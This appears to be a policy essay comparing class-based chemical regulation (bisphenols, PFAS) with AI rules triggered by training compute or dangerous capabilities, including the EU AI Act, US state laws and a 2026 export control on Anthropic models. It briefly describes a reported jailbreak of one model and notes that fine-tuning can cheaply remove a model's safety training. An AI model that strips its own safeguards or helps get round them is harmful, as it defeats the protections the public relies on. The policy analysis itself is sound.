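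Shop receipts are the standard example of a restricted chemical being replaced by a similar one. Receipt paper darkens when heated, and for years the chemical responsible was usually bisphenol A (BPA), which can interfere with hormones. The EU all but banned BPA in receipt paper from January 2020. Many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S (BPS), and its use in receipts roughly doubled between 2018 and 2019 as they prepared for the ban. BPS has a similar structure to BPA and turned out to have similar effects. In January 2023 the EU added it to its list of substances of very high concern because it can harm reproduction and disrupt hormones. For at least three years, the ban had probably done little for the health of people who handled receipts.

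The EU's December 2024 ban on BPA in food packaging also covers other bisphenols that the EU has classified as hazardous in certain ways, such as causing cancer or disrupting hormones. The rule uses chemical structure to define the group and hazard to decide which members to ban. This makes the ban less likely to cover harmless bisphenols, but a new bisphenol stays outside it until someone has tested and classified it.

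The problem is much larger for PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances). They are nicknamed "forever chemicals" because the bonds between carbon and fluorine are so strong that the chemicals hardly break down. They repel water and grease and withstand heat, so manufacturers use them in raincoats, frying pans, firefighting foam and computer chips. Some PFAS cause serious harm, including cancer and reduced fertility. There isn't enough data to tell whether most of the others are harmful.

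The European Court of Auditors found in *The EU approach to PFAS ("forever chemicals")* (2026) that restricting a single PFAS takes the EU five years on average, and that companies often replace the banned substance with another PFAS. The auditors estimated that about 10,000 PFAS exist, of which more than 1,400 are in production and use. Restricting those 1,400 in batches of 50, at five years per batch, would take 140 years. REACH is supposed to follow the principle of "no data, no market", but the auditors concluded that this had remained largely theoretical for PFAS. Part of the reason is probably that REACH has tonnage thresholds and exempts polymers, the very long molecules found in non-stick coatings, from registration.

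These figures are a strong case for regulating PFAS as a class. Under a class rule, a company cannot avoid the rule by swapping one PFAS for another, and regulators need not wait for evidence on each substance. A late ban also does much more harm with PFAS than with a chemical that breaks down in a week, because PFAS that have already escaped stay in the water for generations.

Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), a recent example, is one of the smallest PFAS, and many larger ones degrade into it. Regulators worried less about it than about long-chain PFAS. In June 2026, according to Terra Daily's *EU agency says 'forever chemical' TFA toxic for human reproduction*, ECHA's risk committee recommended classifying it as toxic to reproduction. ECHA also described its contamination of water as very long-lasting. The recommendation concerns hazard and does not show that the amounts of TFA now in drinking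 water harm anyone. If they do, there will be no quick way to remove the TFA.

### The EU's PFAS restriction

In 2023 the authorities of five countries (Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden) proposed an EU restriction on all PFAS in all uses, with exceptions. They defined the class by structure. With a few exclusions, a substance is a PFAS if its molecule contains at least one carbon atom carrying two or three fluorine atoms and no hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine. *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, by the law firm CMS, says the proposal would cover about 14,000 chemicals and calls it the most comprehensive restriction yet proposed under REACH. The firm's figure and the auditors' differ by some 4,000, which gives an idea of how little anyone knows about the class as a whole.

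The chemical industry objects that a structural definition groups together substances with little in common. It covers both PFOA, a carcinogen that builds up in the body, and PTFE, the plastic best known as Teflon, whose molecules are mostly too big for the body to absorb. It even covers fluoxetine, the antidepressant sold as Prozac, though the 2023 proposal exempted the active ingredients of medicines because other laws already regulate them. Supporters of restricting plastics such as PTFE reply that factories have released other, more harmful PFAS while making them, and that the plastic itself never breaks down. These are fair points about manufacturing and disposal, but they do not show that a finished pan or a heart implant is dangerous to the person who has it. Stricter limits on factory emissions might deal with part of the problem.

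The proposal handles this over-inclusion by exempting particular uses. The restriction covers the whole class, and each industry has to show why its use should continue and for how long, so the burden of missing evidence falls on the manufacturer instead of the regulator. The law firm Covington reported in *ECHA launches a new public consultation on a proposed universal ban* (2026) that the March opinions of ECHA's two scientific committees would remove or greatly reduce many of the exemptions in the original proposal. The changes would affect medicines, medical devices and cosmetics. The risk committee also wanted the remaining users to have a plan for managing PFAS at each site and to report their emissions.

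Deciding on exemptions requires expertise about each use, and a universal class has many uses. In slides from June, ECHA (2026) listed eight sectors that the proposing countries had assessed after the public consultation but the committees had not evaluated in detail. They include seals, machinery, explosives, military equipment and some medical applications. The Commission will therefore have less independent advice about which exemptions to grant in those sectors, including for uses where PFAS may prevent a worse accident, such as gaskets in chemical plants.

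ECHA's committee on costs and benefits adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, as Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* reports. The opinion is advisory and supports a ban on PFAS, with exceptions for justified uses. ECOticias' *La Agencia Europea de Sustancias y Mezclas Químicas (ECHA) respalda la restricción* (2026) reports that ECHA will send the opinions to the European Commission by the end of the year, the Commission will draft the restriction, and the member states will then vote on it. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) gives early 2027 as the planned date for the legislation. Companies would then have transition periods, some long.

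Enforcement will be difficult even after that. Laboratories cannot test a raincoat for thousands of separate substances, and they have no reference samples for many of them. The 2023 proposal therefore uses total fluorine as a proxy. If a product contains more than a set amount, the supplier has to prove on request where the fluorine comes from. But somebody still has to run the test, and the European Court of Auditors found that a third of member states had carried out no targeted checks for compliance with existing PFAS restrictions between 2020 and 2025.

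The auditors blame the breadth of the proposal for much of the delay, and report that nobody has started another PFAS restriction at EU level since 2023. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in NewsIreland.EU's *Race to defuse EU forever chemicals 'bomb'* (2026), called the proposal's complexity "unprecedented". Officials waiting for one rule to cover everything have had less reason to deal with the groups of PFAS they already know to be harmful.

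Regulators have continued to restrict narrower groups of PFAS by other routes. Générations Futures' *PFAS* (2026) reported on 4 December that the EU had listed a family of long-chain PFAS, with backbones of 9 to 21 carbon atoms, as persistent organic pollutants. The listing covers 13 chain lengths that behave much alike, so it avoids both the slowness of regulating one substance at a time and the arguments over frying pans and heart implants. However, manufacturers can still try shorter chains. The EU restricted the eight-carbon version, PFOA, in 2020, but restrictions on some uses of the six-carbon version began to apply only in 2026.

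## AI rules that apply by model type and training compute

AI law uses training compute as a proxy, much as chemical law uses tonnage. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses unusually serious risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Three American states have passed laws on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and define them by a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

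### Why lawmakers chose compute

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No model on the market had exceeded that threshold at the time, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators later reused the 10²⁶ figure.

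The policy researchers Toner and Fist, who discussed compute thresholds at a series of workshops, give the main reasons for using them. More training compute usually makes a given type of model more capable, and compute is fairly easy to define and measure. The largest training runs at the time cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold would spare small firms without a separate exemption. Developers also know how much compute they will use before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips, whereas nobody can test what a model does until it exists.

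Toner and Fist did not expect compute to be enough by itself. New methods might need less of it, and strict duties would give developers a reason to calculate their compute in ways that make it look lower. They compared this with American banking, where some customers split large payments to avoid the mandatory reporting of transactions above $10,000.

### Estimating a model's compute

For many language models, a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

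training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. The next table applies the formula to two invented models.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
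|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion | 30 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| EU threshold of 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| State threshold of 10²⁶ | Below | Below |

The larger model resembles Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, which the research group Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, a training run on 10,000 H100s would pass the EU threshold in about 23 days and the state threshold in about 234.

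The rule of thumb works for *dense* models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters used per token gives the correct figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well below the EU threshold. Someone who counted all of them by mistake would get 6.0 × 10²⁵ and conclude that the model was well above it.

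### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU first regulates a type of model, then adds duties based on training compute. The AI Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. Because this definition is hard to apply, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. If the test and the definition disagree, the definition prevails. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech passes the test but is not general-purpose. A chess or weather model trained with the same compute fails the test. Providers of general-purpose models must generally document them, adopt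 a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses *systemic risk*. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating these models "according to their capabilities". This is legally correct because compute only creates a presumption, but compute determines which providers have to notify the Commission. They must do so within two weeks of knowing that their model will exceed the threshold, which may be before training begins.

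A provider can try to rebut the presumption with actual or forecast benchmark results showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a risk that still exists. The duties apply while the Commission decides. Because the comparison is with the best current models, rebuttal becomes easier as those models improve. The provider of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would have had a weak case in 2024 but would have a much better one now for the same model.

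The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this power could apply to ESM3, a biology model that generates proteins. ESM3's training took about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold but ten times the threshold Biden's order set for biological models. Before designating ESM3, the Commission would also have to accept it as general-purpose, and the indicative test is based on generating language, images or video, not proteins. A narrow model could therefore be dangerous in its own field but fall outside the law because of its type.

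A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the larger model in the table, that is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is one-third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to the law firm Freshfields. A modifier who knows the larger model's history may therefore use nearly four times as much compute as one who does not. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that fine-tuning, a further round of training on narrower data, can defeat the controls built into a model. Removing a model's safety training takes far less compute than either limit, so someone who did this to a downloaded model would probably not become a provider.

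These duties have applied since August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

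### The American threshold of 10²⁶

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a *foundation model* trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The law addresses catastrophes, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it applies to any developer that starts training a model with enough compute, whether or not that model could cause a catastrophe. Developers with high revenue have larger duties.

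New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's law by covering models distilled from frontier models, though it also required a model's compute to have cost at least $100 million. The Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois used the same threshold in SB 315. The Illinois law and the amended New York law take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and said the three states were beginning to create a de facto national framework.

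| Law | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, rebuttable | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | Bipartisan House discussion draft in August 2026 |

The state laws treat modified models differently from the EU. California adds the compute used for fine-tuning and other material changes to the original training run's total, and Illinois does much the same, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ therefore has a frontier model. The law is less clear when a start-up fine-tunes another company's model. The modified model's total may be above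 the threshold, but California defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, which seems to exclude the start-up. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* still listed which companies the policy should cover among the choices California had to make in implementing the law.

### China's list of technologies

On 16 October 2026, China published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export it would control, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and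 that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The controls would therefore cover a company that installed a restricted model on a foreign server, but not one that let foreign customers use the same model through an app. This distinction makes little sense as a way to prevent misuse, because a criminal can ask the same questions through the app. It makes more sense if the aim is to keep technology from foreign competitors, who learn much less from using a model than from holding a copy of it. The controls will also need updating as new methods appear, just as the lists of pathogens and chemicals do.

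### More models above the line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because developers keep using more compute to train them. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, it increases tenfold roughly every 17 months.

Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP through mid-2025. Its central estimates put only two of them above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would pass 10²⁶ by combining trends in investment, chip prices and the length of training runs with the historical spread of compute across models.

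| Scenario | Above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 | Above 10²⁶ by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

The counts leave out unannounced models and treat all versions built on one training run as a single model. They also miss many smaller models, so they understate how many models low thresholds cover. At least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, but only 156 of them met Epoch AI's notability criteria. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will pass the EU's higher threshold by the end of 2028.

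The Center for Data Innovation sees the growing number of covered models as a fault, because lawmakers meant to cover a handful and will soon cover a couple of hundred. Whether it is a fault depends on what "frontier" means. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the cutting edge, which change as the field advances, from models above a certain level of danger, which keep growing in number. If the law is meant to give officials a view of the newest and least understood systems, it no longer needs to cover a model from three years ago. But if the worry is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, officials have no reason to stop regulating it just because 200 others could do the same.

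A threshold set relative to the largest training run would cover few models. In Epoch AI's median scenario, about 11 notable models released in 2030 would have more than a tenth of the compute of the largest. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether the law would apply to it, since a rival's bigger run could raise the threshold above its model's compute. Older models would also drop out of regulation whether or not they had become safe.

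### Efficiency and distillation

Developers also learn to get the same ability from less compute by improving data, training methods and model designs. Estimates of the pace vary widely. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, which is towards the low end of the estimates, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in one year would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, below both the American and the European thresholds.

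It is hard to correct a compute threshold by changing the number. Growing training budgets are a reason to raise it, since it would otherwise cover too many models, but efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, since they let models below the threshold gain dangerous abilities. One remedy is to count "effective compute", which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as a way to account for more efficient algorithms. But people would have to agree on how much more efficient each new method is, and the measure would lose much of the simplicity of counting operations.

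Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, poses a sharper problem for rules based on training compute. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) compared models on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. A model with 8 billion parameters, distilled from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, scored 86 percent. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, scored 85.7 percent but took nearly 60,000 times as much compute to train, by the paper's estimate.

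That ratio seems far too large. It appears to count only the distillation, although the small model started from Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained on about 36 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that training took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The large model was trained on a similar number of tokens and uses about 22 billion of its parameters for each one, which gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The real ratio is therefore closer to three, and both models are below the EU threshold. A mathematics test is also a narrow basis for saying that two models are equally capable. The comparison does show that distillation can greatly improve a small model with little extra compute, since the distilled model did much better than the ordinary 8-billion-parameter version.

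EU rules count only part of the compute that goes into a distilled model. Suppose that the 400-billion-parameter model wrote 1 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens used to train the 30-billion-parameter one. Writing them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²³ FLOP. If the text is private, the developer has to add this to the small model's 1.8 × 10²⁴, for a total of 2.6 × 10²⁴. The small model remains well below the threshold because the Commission's guidelines leave out the 3.6 × 10²⁵ spent on training the larger one. Including that figure would produce odd results too, because a tiny model trained on a few thousand answers from a large model would itself count as a large one. New York originally named distilled models separately, which dealt with the problem more directly, but the state has repealed that approach.

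### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

Training compute does not measure how much computing a model does when someone uses it. *Reasoning models* work through a problem at length before answering, and developers can also have a model try a problem many times. If a model has a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw in a piece of software on each independent attempt, its chance of finding the flaw at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. The repeated attempts do not change the model's parameters or its legal status.

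Ansari finds that none of the main threshold regimes counts inference compute. He suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. His figures are illustrative, not measured, and will not hold for every task. Repeated attempts help most when a right answer is quick to recognise, as with a software exploit that either works or fails. They help much less with a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to try. Users also have to pay for inference each time, which limits how many people can use an ability obtained this way, though the price may not deter a government or a criminal group.

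Software around the model can also add ability. A developer can turn a chatbot into an agent that carries out long tasks by giving the model a web browser, a memory and permission to run code. Under Sun and colleagues' proposed definitions, these additions change the system but not the model, so the model's training compute would not include them.

Reinforcement learning is easier to fit into the law because it changes the parameters. The model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training shifts the parameters towards whatever scored well. California names reinforcement learning in its definition. The EU treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a model that started at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP crosses the threshold if later training adds 2 × 10²⁴. Providers therefore have to keep counting compute after release.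 This is harder for outsiders, who may be able to work out the compute used in the main run from published parameter and token counts but rarely know how many practice attempts followed.

### Disputes over the count

The Commission's general rule is that developers count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with exceptions that rest on judgment. A developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100 if it keeps them private. If it publishes them, it need not count any of that compute, because nobody could later tell the examples from other public data. A developer near the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing a dataset, although this would also help its competitors. Developers also leave out compute used for failed experiments that taught their staff something, and for training auxiliary models,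 such as one that scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

Estimates of training compute may be wrong by up to 30 percent of the reported figure. A provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could have a true total of 1.17 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ threshold. An error of this size matters much more for a model designed to stay just below the threshold than for one at 10²⁶.

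Regulators rely on developers to report their own training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this reliance as a common feature of the regimes it compares. Independent estimates are a weak check because many developers publish too little. Epoch AI has high-precision estimates for only 9 of the 33 models it covers. For some of the others, it infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in tests on models with known compute. One test put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴.

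The American company Inflection reported training its Inflection-2.5 model with 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would have been about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI recorded 10²⁵ FLOP instead, because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much. That inference may be right, but it relies on a link between compute and ability that efficiency gains weaken. Inflection might have learned to train better models with less compute.

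### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds generally argue, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* does, that compute may be most useful as an initial metric for finding models that need closer examination. Few of them say that it measures danger. Ansari also accepts compute as a pre-screen. The tritium threshold for fusion plants works in much the same way.

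The defence best answers the objection that the rules cover models they shouldn't, because the first duties can be light and the EU lets providers argue that the heavier ones shouldn't apply to them. It is weaker if hundreds of providers request exemptions at once, since the Commission has to examine each case.

A law that uses a compute threshold needs another way to cover the dangerous models that the threshold misses. In the EU, the Commission can bring such models under the rules by designating them, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But the compute test does not require developers below the threshold to notify anyone, so the Commission has to learn of the danger some other way. California's statute contains no comparable power. It encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents with smaller foundation models, and the legislature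 acknowledged that such models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

*The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments could restrain the development of advanced AI, argues that a training threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Distributed training, which spreads one run across many small clusters, could undermine the first condition. Governments might respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled adversary might evade these measures. Efficiency gains and distillation could also make models below the threshold dangerous, a problem that better chip monitoring would not solve.

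Defenders also say that lawmakers can update the number. The Commission can change the EU threshold by a *delegated act*, which does not require a new law, but it has been slow to do so. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September 2025. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April 2026 experts and governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ when Ansari compared the regimes in September.

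By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition, but only the legislature can change it. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the result. The statute also requires the department to keep the definition aimed at the frontier of AI development, and does not mention a fixed level of danger. If the legislature adopts a recommendation to raise the threshold, models that California regulates today could fall outside the law even though they are no safer.

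## AI rules that apply by dangerous capability

A rule can also cover an AI model because of what it can do, such as break into a protected network or guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. Of all the kinds of AI rule, this is the closest to classifying chemicals by toxicity. Developers have included tests for dangerous capabilities in their own safety policies since 2023, and the EU's AI Act contains a loose version of such a test. In June 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to build a capability test for hacking. Ten days later, well before the test was due, the Commerce Department restricted two models.

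### From a harm to a duty

The drafter of a capability trigger first names a harm, such as criminals shutting down the computers of a city's hospitals. The drafter then identifies the ability that would let people who could not do this before do it now, which might be finding unknown flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. Next, the drafter sets a *capability threshold*, the level of that ability above which extra duties apply, and chooses a test to show whether a model has reached it. Finally, the drafter specifies the duties.

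Two AI developers' policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has a "High" level for hacking, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

| Step | OpenAI, hacking | Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Severe damage from cyberattacks | Mass casualties |
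| Ability | Carrying out attacks, or finding and exploiting flaws | Helping people to make and use a weapon |
| Threshold | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | The model gives significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree |
| Typical tests | Hacking exercises and simulated networks | Questioning by experts, and trials of people working with and without the model |
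| Duty | Adequate safeguards before release | Stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model |

Both thresholds describe an ability in words. Toxicity can be measured as a lethal dose, such as 40 milligrams per kilogram, but "significant help" has no unit, so applying these thresholds depends heavily on how accurate the tests are.

Whether a model reaches a capability threshold also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons counts the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021. Suppose an amateur had a 1 percent chance of making a weapon with those tools, and each of five successive models raises the chance by 2 percentage points. If the threshold is a 5-point rise over the tools already on the market, none of the models reaches it, even though the fifth gives the amateur an 11 percent chance. The third model reaches it if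 the comparison is always with 2021. A drawback of the fixed date is that restricting the fifth model achieves little while anyone can still use the fourth.

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these thresholds themselves and can rewrite them. A legal trigger needs a definition that the developer does not control.

### From "dangerous" to "high-impact"

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed regulating highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. An appendix discussed how a law might define "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The proposal covered models that "could" be dangerous because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, and people sometimes discover them only after release, so a rule that waited for proof might start too late. But a developer can't look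 up whether a model meets that standard, so as a first approximation the paper suggested covering any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order used the same number a few months later. Lawmakers mostly took the compute threshold from the proposal, rather than its definition based on hazard.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "high-impact capabilities" instead of "dangerous capabilities", and its test compares a model with the most advanced models rather than asking what harm it could do. A model that led the field in translation and poetry could meet the test even if it couldn't hurt anyone. A model that can help someone make a pathogen could stop meeting it as other models improved.

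When the European Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold, it uses a list of criteria in an annex to the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
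- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Only the evaluations directly measure what a model can do, and no item on the list mentions a harm. The two items about users measure exposure, much as tonnage does for chemicals. The list is broad enough for the Commission to apply the rules to a small but dangerous model, but that model's developer would get very little warning from it.

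In the EU and California, compute usually determines whether a developer comes under the law, and capability thresholds that the developer writes help determine how much it must then do. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lets providers show that they comply with the law. Signatories with the largest models must examine four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation) and define levels of risk in terms of measurable capabilities. California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to explain how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe.

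### Executive Order 14409

The White House order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, classifies AI models by their capabilities, not by their training compute or their developer's revenue. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides which models have reached that threshold.

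The order asked the agencies to design a voluntary framework for this category and attaches no compulsory duty to it. Under the framework, a developer could find out whether a model under development was covered, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The government would help select these partners, which would get the model before the public. The aim is to let operators of power grids and banks find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers have the same tool. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

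The administration presented this as a middle course. It had dismantled its predecessor's rules as burdensome but accepted that advanced AI raised new national security problems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers stayed out, the criteria were too narrow, or 30 days was too short to find the dangers.

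### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day.

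Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause of the export control was a *jailbreak*, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the administration's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that Sacks said made a cyber weapon operable. By this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort when it refused.

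Anthropic gave a very different account of the demonstration. It said someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak, according to the company. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

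Sacks and Anthropic disagreed partly about the facts, and the letter gave no details that would settle this. They were also describing different things. Sacks described what a user could do with Fable 5, while Anthropic described only what a user could do with it that GPT-5.5 did not already allow. Publishing a threshold would have required specifying which of these counts.

The letter did not formally apply a capability test. One of the rules it cited lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, so it depends on who might use the item and for what. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about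 foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for restricting every foreigner in the world on that basis.

It is also doubtful that answering a question over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user receives the model's answer but not its parameters or code. The department treated remote use of software as outside export law in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access to controlled technology under that law, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already applied. The department's best answer is probably that a foreign laboratory could use such access for distillation. The essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules on releases to foreigners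 inside the country do not cover that version. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter on 23 June.

The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when he withdrew the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. These events don't establish whether the models had become less capable, the safeguards had improved or officials had changed their minds about the danger.

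### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

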